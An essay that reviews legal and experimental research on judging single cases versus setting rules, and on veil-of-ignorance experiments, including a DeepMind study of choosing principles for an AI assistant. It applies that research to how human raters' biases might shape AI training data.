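Schauer's argument would be stronger with direct evidence that the facts of a case can change a person's view of a general question. Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) reports an experiment by the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon that comes close to providing it.

Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked people to judge a libel suit against someone for material he had posted on an internet bulletin board. American law gives newspapers extra protection from such suits, so the participants also had to decide whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper. Some read that the defendant had good character traits, and others read that he had bad ones.

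People who read the flattering description were more inclined to find for the defendant. The description also changed their answers about the newspaper comparison, which concerned a whole medium and had nothing to do with how pleasant the defendant was. They adjusted their view of the general question to fit the verdict they wanted.

The experimenters varied the description, so they could attribute the difference to it. The result supports the part of Schauer's argument about wanting the right party to win. It is weaker evidence on whether people mistake an odd case for a typical one, because nobody had to estimate what other bulletin-board disputes would look like. The participants also had to reach a verdict, and they might have answered more consistently if the experimenters had asked only about the comparison.

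Individual awards can also depend on details that a legislature would be unlikely to put in a rule. Rachlinski describes a study in which people set compensation for a pilot who survived a plane crash and then died while walking to safety. They were willing to award more if he had walked 99 miles than if he had walked one, apparently because it was easier to imagine him surviving. Sunstein and colleagues found that which of two cases receives the larger punitive award can change when people see the cases together instead of one at a time.

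### Rachlinski's defence of building from cases

Rachlinski agrees with Schauer about these weaknesses but holds that neither way of making law is superior. Legislators look at a problem as a whole, which helps them notice trade-offs and social causes but can hide differences between individuals.

One of these is excessive tailoring. In the late 1970s, chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Congress responded with a law that made anyone who had dumped waste at an abandoned site, and any past or present owner of the land, liable for the clean-up, even if they had been careful. The law suited Love Canal, where many homeowners faced one company that was easy to identify and could afford to pay. At other sites, some of the companies had gone bankrupt, so the remaining ones paid the whole bill. The strict clean-up standards also wasted money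 on empty rural land.

Rachlinski compares this to overfitting in statistics. A formula with enough adjustable parts can match past observations very closely, including their random variation, and then predict new observations worse than a cruder formula would. Statisticians can test for this, but a legislature has no equivalent test for a bill.

Judges are less able to overfit, in his view, because they have fewer tools. They can mostly just order someone to pay or to stop, whereas a legislature can tax, subsidise, license or ban. Judges also see the same problem again with different facts, and over time they sort a wide variety of disputes into a few categories. American courts, for example, have reduced all the ways a product can injure someone to three: a manufacturing defect, a defective design or a failure to warn.

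This does not answer Schauer's point about representativeness, because a rule can be simple and still draw the line in the wrong place. Love Canal is also an awkward example for anyone defending law made from cases, since a single vivid case led Congress astray. It suggests that the danger comes more from relying on one example than from whether a court or a legislature does so. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) reach much the same conclusion in *The Trouble with Cases*. They argue that regulators and legislators also make poor policy when they generalise from a few striking cases, and that the cases which attract enough attention to change policy are systematically unusual.

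Rachlinski's point about perspective is the most useful for the campaign example. Suppose banks attract customers with a low interest rate that soon rises. A legislature considering a ban sees customers who would gain and banks that would lose. Courts sometimes hear from a customer asking for money back, and sometimes from a bank asking a customer to pay. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, so judges who see the dispute from both sides may notice that their sympathies depend on who is asking. Raters who saw requests from party A one day and party B the next could notice the same thing.

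### Sherwin on looking up earlier cases

Common-law judges are traditionally not supposed to look at one case alone. Sherwin argues in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006) that two familiar habits partly correct the distortion Schauer describes. Judges check whether an earlier decision binds them, and if none does, they look for analogies among cases with similar facts.

Suppose an existing rule would give a harsh result in the current case and the judge is tempted to rewrite it. To find out what the rule is, she has to read at least one earlier case, where she will usually see the rule working as intended. If no rule applies and she has to invent one, she at least has several sets of facts in mind.

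Sherwin thinks analogy is a weak form of reasoning, but that looking for analogies can still help judges. In one of her examples, two landowners claim the same cave. One owns the ground above it, and the other owns the entrance. Earlier courts had given underground minerals to the owner of the surface, so by analogy the cave goes to the surface owner too. But no resemblance between caves and minerals settles the matter. The analogy works only if there is a good reason for a rule that gives everything underground to the surface owner. Still, the judge learns about the mineral cases by looking for an analogy, and that broadens her view.

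The correction has drawbacks. Courts that follow earlier decisions also repeat earlier mistakes, and reported cases went through the same selection as the new one. Sherwin acknowledges that she has no data. She also worries that judges will follow earlier decisions only as long as they don't examine the habit too closely, because a judge who sees that an old rule gives the wrong result has a good reason to ignore it.

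### When a judge knows that the case is unusual

Schauer's judge is wrong about how typical the case is. A judge can also know that a case is unusual and bend the law anyway. The old saying that hard cases make bad law refers to judges who change a generally good rule because it would be cruel to the person in court.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that applying a sound rule would do 40 units of harm to one sympathetic party, while a new rule that spares them would do one unit of harm in each of 100 later cases. A judge who cares equally about everyone keeps the rule, since 100 is more than 40. A judge who gives people in later cases 30% of the weight she gives the party before her counts those 100 units as 30, and changes the rule. Showing her more cases wouldn't help, because she isn't mistaken about how much harm they involve.

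Shahshahani's *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* uses formal models to study how the characteristics of a case influence the law that judges make from it. The full theory, published in 2025, defines several ways a case can be hard and derives the conditions under which a court will make bad law in response. It also explains some judicial practices that look like evasions, such as deciding a case in an unpublished opinion, limiting an earlier ruling to its facts or dismissing a claim on a technicality. Each lets judges avoid a hardship without changing the rule for everyone else.

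On this theory, letting judges make exceptions is valuable mainly because it keeps them from rewriting the law out of sympathy. Strong remedies can similarly backfire, because a court that knows recognising a right will lead to a drastic order in an unappealing case may define the right too narrowly for everyone. A mathematical model can show that these effects follow from its assumptions about what judges care about, but not how often real judges behave this way.

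The theory also implies that forbidding exceptions can distort a rule if the people applying it can also amend it, because they may reshape it to fit the hardest cases. Lawmakers often assume that forbidding exceptions will instead give them a good rule that is occasionally harsh.

### Evidence from federal sentencing

Before November 1987, an American federal judge could usually choose any sentence up to a high maximum, and a parole board later decided how much of it the prisoner served. Congress then replaced this system with binding guidelines written by the new US Sentencing Commission. A table gave the judge a narrow range of months based on the seriousness of the offence, on a scale of 43 levels, and the offender's criminal record, in six categories. In January 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Researchers can therefore compare judges before the guidelines, while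 they were binding and after they became advisory.

Judges in different cities see different crimes, so comparing their average sentences reveals little about how harsh each judge is. But many courthouses assign cases more or less at random, so over enough cases, each judge there gets a similar mix of offences and offenders. If one judge still gives consistently longer sentences, the difference probably comes from the judge rather than the cases.

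Some differences will arise by luck, and researchers have to remove them. For judges with n cases each,

variance of judges' average sentences = variance due to the judges + (variance between cases) / n

Suppose that sentences vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 40 months, and each judge hears 100 cases. Luck then contributes 1,600/100 = 16 to the variance of the averages. If the researchers observe a variance of 34, they can attribute 18 to the judges, which is a standard deviation of about 4.2 months. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, two judges picked at random would differ by about 4.8 months on average. (These figures are invented, though not far from the real ones.)

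Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, used a more elaborate version of this method. They estimated that two typical judges with comparable cases differed in average sentence by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93, under the guidelines. The gap shrank more in percentage terms than in months because sentences had become longer overall.

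Random assignment shows that judges differed within each period, but not why the difference shrank between periods. Congress introduced long mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences at about the same time, and these also restricted judges. The study also measured the sentences judges announced rather than time served, and before 1987 the parole board may have evened out some of the differences when it released prisoners.

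Sentencing patterns after 2005, when the guidelines became advisory, make the guidelines a more plausible cause. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that the differences between judges had doubled since the change. The Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges within each of 30 cities and found that in most of them, a defendant's sentence had come to depend more on which judge got the case. Judges therefore became more alike after the guidelines were introduced, then less alike after the guidelines were loosened, which is hard to explain by the drug laws alone.

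The most serious objection is that binding rules moved discretion from judges to prosecutors. Prosecutors choose the charge, and under binding guidelines the charge strongly affects the sentence. Suppose two people sold the same quantity of a drug, and one prosecutor brings a charge with a ten-year minimum while another doesn't. The two sellers can get very different sentences even if their judges follow the rules exactly and would agree on both cases. Researchers studying differences between judges would find none here and count the rules as a success.

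Yang found that prosecutors were selective about mandatory minimums and appeared to consider which judge had the case. Some of the measured difference between judges may therefore come from how prosecutors respond to them.

All these figures measure consistency between judges, so they don't show that the decisions were impartial. For years the guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. The rule didn't mention race, but most of the people sentenced for crack were Black. Judges who applied the rule faithfully would agree with one another, and they would all pass on any unfairness in it.

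Studies disagree about whether racial gaps in sentencing widened after 2005, when judges gained more freedom. In *Free at Last?* (2015), Yang found that the gap between the sentences of Black and comparable white defendants grew by almost two months after the change. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013), Starr and Rehavi found no evidence that the change had widened the gap, and traced more than half of the otherwise unexplained difference to prosecutors' decisions about mandatory minimums. Binding rules probably made judges more consistent with one another, but it is much less clear that they made the whole system treat people more equally.

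### From judges to raters

Unlike a judge, a rater faces no litigants who could go to prison or lose a house because of the decision, so raters should be less tempted to bend a rule out of sympathy. They may still be tempted when someone making a request describes a sick child or an abusive partner, because they may want that person to get help whatever the rule says.

Raters also don't set precedent. A judge's stated reason binds later courts, but a rater usually doesn't know what the previous rater chose. Schauer's argument is about people who write a general rule while deciding a case, which a rater who only picks the better answer doesn't do. The reward model generalises from thousands of such choices, so a single vivid request has little influence.

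The choice of requests matters more. If a developer collects them mainly from complaints, the raters will see the failures of existing behaviour far more often than its successes, just as a court does. Unlike a court, a developer can draw requests at random from ordinary use. That would remove much of the selection problem without asking anyone to write a rule.

Schauer's warning applies most directly to a rater who sees one request before proposing a rule. If that request is for a campaign message that gives the other side's voters a false polling date, the rater may propose that the assistant refuse all campaign messages, although most are harmless. Showing no example might not help, because the rater would probably think of one, and perhaps a stranger one. Showing a varied set of requests should work better, for the reason Sherwin gives about precedents. The developer could also show raters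 how other people decided similar cases, but the raters' judgements would then no longer be independent, so agreement between them would mean less.

Kaplow's calculation gives a different result for an AI system because the system handles so many cases. Spread over millions of requests, 450 extra hours of drafting adds almost nothing per request. The effort of applying the norm and the harm from its mistakes then matter most, and when a machine applies the norm, the harm from mistakes will usually be the larger of the two. A developer therefore has a good reason to pay for detailed rules, provided that the extra detail reduces mistakes and doesn't just fit the examples the drafters had in mind.

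The sentencing evidence concerns people who apply rules that somebody else wrote, so it doesn't show whether the people who write the rules will be fair. It gives some reason to expect raters to agree more when they have a binding rule, though they can also read the same rule differently. The objection about prosecutors also applies here. Under the rule "help any party that asks for a campaign message", someone still has to decide whether a request is for a campaign message or for disinformation. A supporter of party A who makes that decision can turn party B away without breaking the rule.

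## Experiments in which people choose without knowing their own position

A supporter of party A can bend a rule in A's favour only because they know which party is theirs. Since the 1980s, experimenters have tried taking that knowledge away. Some assign people's positions at random after they choose, and others ask people to imagine they could be anyone affected by a decision.

Many of these experimenters wanted to know what people choose behind a veil of ignorance, and whether Rawls or Harsanyi had predicted those choices correctly. Fewer compared people behind a veil with people who knew their position, which is the only way to show whether a veil makes anyone more impartial.

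### Groups that agreed on how to share income

In the best-known experiment, published in 1987, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey asked small groups of students to agree on a principle for distributing income. The students had never studied Rawls or theories of justice. They knew that each would later be randomly assigned to an income class and paid under the principle their group had chosen.

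The groups had four principles to choose from. They could make the lowest income as high as possible, which is Rawls's difference principle, or make the average as high as possible. They could also raise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income (a floor), or while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. A group that wanted a floor or a limit had to say how large it should be. With a floor of 10 and a largest gap of 20, each principle picks a different row of this invented table:

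| Distribution | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Mean | Principle that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 20 | 30 | 46 | 25 | Highest average |
| **B** | 12 | 18 | 26 | 36 | 23 | Highest average with a floor |
| **C** | 15 | 17 | 20 | 24 | 19 | Highest lowest income |
| **D** | 10 | 19 | 23 | 28 | 20 | Highest average with a limited gap |

Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Paulo and Pölzler report that no group chose the difference principle and that other researchers have replicated the result.

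How strongly this counts against Rawls depends on how high the floor is. Under the floor principle, a group that raises the floor from 10 to 13 would choose C, as it would under the difference principle. A group that lowers it to 4 would choose A, which has the poorest bottom position, so two people who both endorse a guaranteed minimum can still want very different societies.

Ogami, Taniguchi and Shibutani (2018) got a result closer to Rawls's prediction. Their participants knew how incomes were distributed in several imaginary societies but not who they would be in them, and they preferred a higher lowest income to a higher average. Some of the difference may be due to the method, because the researchers worked out how much weight people gave to each feature of a society rather than asking groups to argue about named principles.

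Neither experiment shows that the veil made people fairer. Paulo and Pölzler object that many such studies imitate the original position as a whole without isolating the veil's effect, so students who already knew their income class might have agreed on a floor too. The veil also hid income but not sex or race, so students could still favour people of their own sex or race.

### Caution or concern for others

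A selfish person might also pick B. With logarithmic utility and an equal chance of each position, the average utility is 3.05 for B, 2.93 for C and D, and 2.90 for A. The groups may have cared about the poorest position, or they may just have been careful with their own money.

In 2002, Olof Johansson-Stenman, Fredrik Carlsson and Dinky Daruvala asked people to choose between hypothetical societies on behalf of an imaginary grandchild. On average, participants were fairly averse to inequality and cared a good deal about how the grandchild's income compared with other people's. Rawls, by contrast, had assumed that the parties behind his veil would be free of envy and wouldn't want to be better off than others for its own sake. The choices are still ambiguous, because someone who picks a more equal society may dislike inequality or may fear that the grandchild will end up at the bottom.

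Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) separated the two motives with three versions of a choice about money. In the first, people knew their own position when they divided money with someone else. In the second, they chose before learning which of the two positions they would get. In the third, they faced the same risk alone, and nobody received the other share.

In an invented example, one position starts with 100 units and the other with nothing, and half of anything moved between them is lost. Someone with logarithmic utility who has an even chance of each position will move 50 units, leaving 50 in one position and 25 in the other. They will do this even if nobody gets the other share, because it protects them against ending up with nothing. If they move 60 units when another person will get the other share, the extra 10 reflect concern about how the two of them compare.

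Schildberg-Hörisch found that both men and women responded to the risk, but only women also chose more equality when someone else was involved. Just 13.7% of participants behaved as the difference principle requires.

Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, treat this as a general feature of the veil. They analyze a choice behind the veil as a combination of two kinds of choice that people can make when they know their own position: how to gamble with their own money, and how to divide money between themselves and someone else when nothing is uncertain.

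When raters don't know their own positions, those positions can't influence the training data, but their attitudes to risk still can. This is a problem for a developer who wants raters' views about fairness. Two raters who agree completely about what people owe each other may still answer differently because one of them is more afraid of losing.

### Judges with nothing to gain

Most raters don't stand to gain or lose money from the answers they compare, so it isn't obvious what a veil of ignorance would hide from them. A developer who wanted to use one would first have to give raters a stake in the answers, or ask them to imagine having one.

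In an experiment whose final results appeared in 2013, Aguiar and colleagues asked three kinds of people how to divide money more fairly after an unfair start. "Veiled stakeholders" would receive one of the shares but didn't know which. "Involved spectators" had also experienced an unfair distribution but decided for other people. "Detached observers" decided for other people and had no such experience.

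Detached observers, who had no stake in the outcome, proposed the fairest divisions. Stakeholders who didn't know their own position proposed less fair ones, partly because of their attitudes to risk, as one would expect from Schildberg-Hörisch's results. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to give detached raters a stake in the outcome, even if they didn't know their own position.

The involved spectators, too, did worse than the detached observers, although they had nothing to gain from the division they were judging. Their own experience probably affected how they judged other people's. Something similar could happen when a rater who was once refused help by an assistant judges a refusal to somebody else.

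The ten invented party supporters aren't detached either. Nobody pays them when the assistant writes a message for party A, but each wants either A or B to win. A veil can help with raters like these only if it weakens loyalties and tastes that have little to do with personal gain.

### Reasoning behind a veil before judging

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments on moral dilemmas, with 6,261 participants. In each, participants first imagined that they might be any of the people affected, and said what they would want for themselves. They then judged an ordinary version of the dilemma. A comparison group judged only the ordinary version.

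In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. Few people normally approve of pushing. Behind the veil, participants imagined an equal chance of being any of the six, so that pushing gave them a 5 in 6 chance of living and not pushing gave them 1 in 6. The researchers applied the same method to three other dilemmas:

| Dilemma | Option that helps more people | Imagined chance of benefiting from it |
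|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Push one person to save five | 5 in 6 |
| Hospital | Give oxygen to nine patients instead of one | 9 in 10 |
| Charity | Cure two people in India of blindness instead of one in the United States | 2 in 3 |
| Self-driving car | Swerve and kill the passenger to save nine pedestrians | 9 in 10 |

In all four dilemmas, people who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the option that helped more people. The charity decision involved real money. According to The Ladders, participants knew the researchers would pick one of them at random and send $200 to that person's chosen charity.

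The participants were mostly in the position of a rater when they gave their final judgements. They weren't on the footbridge or in the hospital, and they had nothing to gain from either charity. The exercise still changed their judgements, so it must have done something other than remove a selfish motive.

The charity case suggests that choosing behind the veil may weaken national loyalty. The participants were American, and those behind the veil imagined a 1 in 3 chance of being an American who could be cured and a 2 in 3 chance of being an Indian who could be (Marketplace, 2020). But the Indian charity also cured twice as many people, so donations to India could have risen because participants cared less about nationality or because they cared more about numbers. If each charity had cured one person, a change in donations would have been easier to attribute to nationality.

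The exercise also makes people think about probabilities, work with numbers and take other people's perspectives, and any of these might have changed their answers. In an experiment with 735 participants, the researchers therefore gave a comparison group a very similar exercise with the odds reversed. This group imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the car's single passenger and a 1 in 10 chance of being one of the nine pedestrians. They did as much arithmetic and took the same perspectives, but these odds gave the passenger's interests far more weight than any pedestrian's. People given the impartial odds were more willing than this group to let the car sacrifice its passenger.

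The reversed exercise isn't neutral, though. A selfish person with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger wants the car to protect the passenger, and may stick to that answer in the second stage to be consistent. Part of the gap between the groups could then come from the reversed odds pushing people the other way. The first three experiments avoid this problem because they compared the veil with no exercise at all, and they still found a shift. Other experiments tested whether the first answer acts as an anchor for the second, and Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring can't explain the effect.

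It is harder to show that a verdict in favour of saving more people is impartial. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several did not hold more impartial views on questions such as how much to give to charity. Someone can approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others because they care equally about all six people, or because pushing him doesn't bother them much. A larger share of "push" answers is therefore weak evidence of impartiality. Checking whether people with different interests or loyalties come to agree is more informative.

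### Age and the last ventilator

The same researchers ran that test early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and published it with other colleagues in 2021. In their dilemma, a doctor has one ventilator left. Staff are already preparing a 65-year-old patient for it when a 25-year-old arrives. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80, and the other will die.

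Participants in the veil group imagined an even chance of being either patient. If the older patient gets the ventilator, he or she dies at 80 and the younger one at 25, an average of 52.5. If the younger patient gets it, the older one dies at 65 and the younger one at 80, an average of 72.5. A selfish person who wants a long life should therefore prefer to save the younger patient. After saying what they wanted for themselves, participants judged whether it was morally acceptable for the doctor to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

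The first study analysed 414 people. Of those who skipped the exercise, 53% found it acceptable, compared with 66% of those who did the exercise. The second study analysed 1,256 people, and the figures were 53% for those who skipped the exercise and 61% for those who did it.

In the second study, the effect depended heavily on the participant's age:

| Participant's age | Acceptable, without the exercise | Acceptable, after the exercise |
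|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | about 65% | about 61% |
| 31–59 | about 47% | about 60% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

(The figures for the two younger groups follow from the odds ratios that the researchers published.)

Without the exercise, people's verdicts varied with their age. After it, the three age groups gave almost the same answer, and the oldest group had gone from mostly opposing the choice to mostly accepting it. Paulo and Pölzler said to look for this pattern, in which a personal characteristic predicts the verdict less well behind a veil. The youngest group's answers hardly changed, which suggests that the exercise did more than make everyone keener on saving years of life.

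It is also relevant to raters who have no stake in a case. The participants were not competing for this ventilator, though some older ones may have feared needing one soon. Their age still affected their judgement of a stranger's case, whether because they identified with the older patient or because they worried about themselves, and the veil exercise reduced that effect.

One weakness of this result is that only 110 of the participants analysed were 60 or over. The analysis also left out people who failed a comprehension check, and the veil exercise was harder to understand. In the first study, 149 people in the veil group passed, compared with 265 in the other group, though random assignment should have made the groups about equal. When the researchers included everyone, the overall shift remained in both studies. But in the second study, the odds that someone over 60 would accept the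 choice after the exercise were then only about 0.7 times those of the youngest group, and there were too few older people to distinguish this from no difference.

Participants' answers behind the veil also varied with their own age. When they said what they wanted for themselves, 83% of the youngest group wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, compared with 62% of the oldest. A 70-year-old who is told to imagine an even chance of being 25 or 65 may still find it easier to imagine being 65.

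The exercise may also favour one side of the argument. It describes each option by who lives, for how long and with what probability. This leaves out other reasons for a choice, such as preferring "first come, first served" because it doesn't discriminate by age. Older participants may have become less biased, or the arithmetic may have distracted them from an objection they still held.

### Known odds and selfish instructions

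Some critics think the exercise relies on selfishness. *Moral Decision Making* objects that Huang and colleagues told people to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective" and gave them exact odds. Someone with a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian will want the car to save the pedestrians, even without thinking about fairness.

Harsanyi would accept this description of the first stage, since he wanted the chooser to be self-interested and uncertain. The second stage is harder to explain this way, because participants were then making a moral judgement about other people, and a selfish person had no reason to prefer either answer.

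The exact odds matter more. Paulo and Pölzler point out that people who don't know the odds, like Rawls's parties, may fear the worst. They also suggest a calculation for the footbridge case. In a society of 1,000 people, each person has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being on the track and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one pushed. Allowing the push therefore raises each person's chance of surviving by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 67 points for someone who is certain to be one of the six.

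Since people have so little to gain, other considerations could easily matter more, such as not wanting to live in a place where strangers may push you off a bridge. These only come up when people think of the choice as a rule for a whole society, so the same person could approve of pushing behind a veil over a single case and reject it behind a veil over the general rule.

*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with different odds, in which Martin, Kusev and Van Schaik gave people an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. At those odds, a selfish person has a 50% chance of surviving whatever the car does. Participants were still more willing to save the larger number than people who saw the dilemma only as the passenger. This counts against a purely selfish explanation, but even odds aren't obviously fairer,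 because they give one passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together.

Bruno and colleagues compared a thick veil modelled on Rawls's, which hid almost everything, with a thinner one modelled on Harsanyi's. In their first study, 239 Italian participants saw the thicker veil, then the thinner one, and finally learned whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian. Reasoning behind a veil affected their choices, and people became less willing to save the larger number when they were personally involved. But the effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants received the information. A rater's verdict might therefore change if a developer changed only the order of the questions.

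Self-interest may also be a smaller problem in some dilemmas than the argument for a veil implies. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes earlier work by Frank and colleagues, who asked people to judge a self-driving car from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Most people who took the passenger's viewpoint favoured sacrificing the passenger, though as a group they were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's viewpoint.

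The exercise doesn't always work when people can keep money for themselves. Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020), in *Does impartial reasoning matter in economic decisions?*, had people reason behind a veil before they divided jointly produced earnings. They expected this to make people think about whoever would benefit least, but the result contradicted this. In another laboratory experiment, people who first stated their moral opinions behind a veil later made more polarised choices, because some of them thought equality was fair and others cared more about efficiency. A developer who used the exercise might get raters who are less biased but agree with each other less.

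### Single cases and general rules behind a veil

Most of these experimenters hid people's positions in a single case. The two-by-two table from the campaign example, filled in with their experiments, looks like this:

| | Own position known | Own position hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Single case** | Schildberg-Hörisch's ordinary division of money; the detached observers of Aguiar and colleagues; the final judgements about the footbridge, hospital, charity and ventilator | Schildberg-Hörisch's veiled division; the veiled stakeholders of Aguiar and colleagues; the veil exercises for the footbridge, hospital, charity and ventilator |
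| **Rule** | The final judgements about how self-driving cars should behave | The principles chosen by Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups; the veil exercise for self-driving cars |

Choosing an income distribution for an imaginary society is harder to classify as setting a general rule or judging a single case, because the choice affects everyone in the society but doesn't set a rule for later cases.

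The footbridge exercise shows that people can choose without knowing their own position and still not be setting a general rule. Participants decided whether one person should be pushed on one occasion, and nothing committed them to the same answer in similar cases. Of Huang and colleagues' four dilemmas, only the self-driving car concerns a policy. Even there, the researchers compared people who had done the exercise with people who hadn't, and everyone judged the same policy. None of these experiments replaced a single case with a general rule while keeping what people knew about their position the same. The results therefore can't show that a rule-making frame would have a similar effect. The same is true of Weidinger and colleagues' work, in which participants chose a principle for an AI assistant without knowing their own position.

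Huang and colleagues' participants knew who they were when they gave their final judgements. A developer can't make raters forget their age or politics, but could ask them to do a short exercise before they start. The ventilator results make this worth trying for questions on which raters divide by age or another identity. The developer would still have to find out how long the effect lasts, because participants judged one dilemma right after the exercise and a rater may judge hundreds.

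### Hiding the parties from the rater

When a rater has no stake, it may be simpler to hide who is asking. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) gives the example of orchestras that auditioned musicians behind a screen and went on to hire a larger proportion of women. The listeners knew their own positions and didn't have to imagine being anyone else.

In the campaign example, a developer could replace both party names with "a political party" before showing the requests to raters. The six supporters of A would then have trouble turning B away, unless they could identify B from the text of the request. They often could, because a request for help defending a particular tax policy reveals a lot about who is asking. Hertwig and colleagues describe the same problem in a widely used medical algorithm that had no information about patients' race. It used past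 spending on health care as a sign of how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with similar conditions, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores.

Hiding a person's identity can also remove information the judge needs. Women are less likely than men to reoffend, even when their criminal history, age and drug use are similar, so a risk assessment that ignores sex tends to overestimate the danger from women and keeps more of them in jail. A rater who can't see that a question about medicine doses came from a 12-year-old will judge the answer as if an adult had asked.

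## The experiment on choosing principles for an AI assistant

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a veil of ignorance to study principles for AI. Gabriel, who had proposed the idea three years earlier, joined the team. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies. Each person chose a principle for an AI assistant, either knowing or not knowing how it would affect them.

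### A game with four unequal fields

Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in what looked like a group of four people, but the other three were bots. Each player had a separate field, and trees grew much more densely in some fields than in others. An AI assistant would add to some players' harvests. The researchers told each participant that they had been picked at random to choose the principle the assistant would follow, and that the other players would never find out who had chosen it.

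The prioritarian principle told the assistant to help whichever players were "most disadvantaged" when the round began. The maximisation principle was "Collect as many trees as possible", which in practice meant helping in the dense fields. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

| | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No assistant** | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 13 |
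| **Prioritarian principle** | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 15 |
| **Maximisation principle** | 4 | 8 | 24 | 32 | 17 |

Participants in the control group learned which field they had before they chose, and those in the veil group learned it afterwards. Someone behind the veil who only wanted the largest expected harvest would choose maximisation, because it averages 17 trees. A cautious person might instead choose the prioritarian principle, which has the higher expected utility if utility is logarithmic (2.63 against 2.53), so caution could again be mistaken for concern about others.

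### How much the veil changed the choice

Weidinger and colleagues report the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't, so if 40% of a group choose the prioritarian principle, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The odds ratio is the veil group's odds divided by the control group's, and 1 means no difference. If 40% of the controls chose the principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would correspond to 63% of the veil group and an odds ratio of 9.3 to 86%. (The researchers' model also adjusted for the controls' fields, so these percentages are only illustrations.)

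| Study | Set-up | People analysed | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic game | 209 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | Basic game, larger sample | 776 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | Players harvest trees in real time | 707 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | Participants know the other players are bots | 213 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 196 | no significant effect | |

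The figure of 9.3 is striking but imprecise. Studies 2 and 3 are better guides because they were much larger and the researchers published their plans in advance. Those studies suggest that the veil increased the odds by a factor of about two or a little more. The analysis left out 407 people who got a comprehension question wrong.

Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, report that the controls tended to choose whichever principle benefited them. Self-interest therefore led people in sparse fields to favour one principle and people in dense fields to favour the other, so removing it would not necessarily have favoured either. Weidinger and colleagues think concern for fairness shifted choices towards helping the worst-off. Caution and the wording of the principles could also have done so.

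### Fairness, caution and wording

After the round, participants explained their choice in their own words. One explained that, not knowing which field was coming, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone". Annotators who didn't know which group a person was in marked every answer that mentioned fairness, equality or equity. These mentions were more common behind the veil in every study except the fourth, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. In study 1 they accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5% and two measures of political leaning for 2.5% and 1%.

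The gap between 51% and 6.5% probably overstates the role of fairness. People gave their reasons after choosing, and "fair" nearly describes the prioritarian principle, so someone who had chosen it out of caution could easily use the word. The measure of risk came from a general questionnaire, which is much less closely connected to this choice.

In study 4, participants knew that the other players were bots, so no other person would gain from the assistant's help, but the veil still moved them towards the prioritarian principle. Mentions of fairness again predicted the choice better than risk attitude did (30% against 9%). This is odd, because insuring oneself against a sparse field makes more sense than being fair to bots. Perhaps people apply habits of fairness without asking who benefits.

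Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2022), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, separated the two motives more carefully. They gave 92 students in China forty pairs of choices. In one choice of each pair, students divided money between a rich and a poor position without knowing which they would get. In the other, they faced the same gamble with nobody else involved. On average the students chose much the same way in both, but individuals differed. When somebody else was involved, 33% cared more about equality and 28% cared more about the total. Another 17% behaved the same in both, and the rest fitted no category. These tastes were unrelated to attitudes to risk, which supports Weidinger and colleagues' view that choices behind the veil don't only reflect caution. However, the students showed no general tendency to favour the worst-off.

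Study 5 tested whether the wording of the principles mattered. Participants saw the same bar charts of who would get what, but the principles were labelled only A and B. The veil had no significant effect on their choices. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle in words before they can reason about it morally. Yet participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the controls (odds ratio 2.4), so they had apparently thought about it even without worded principles.

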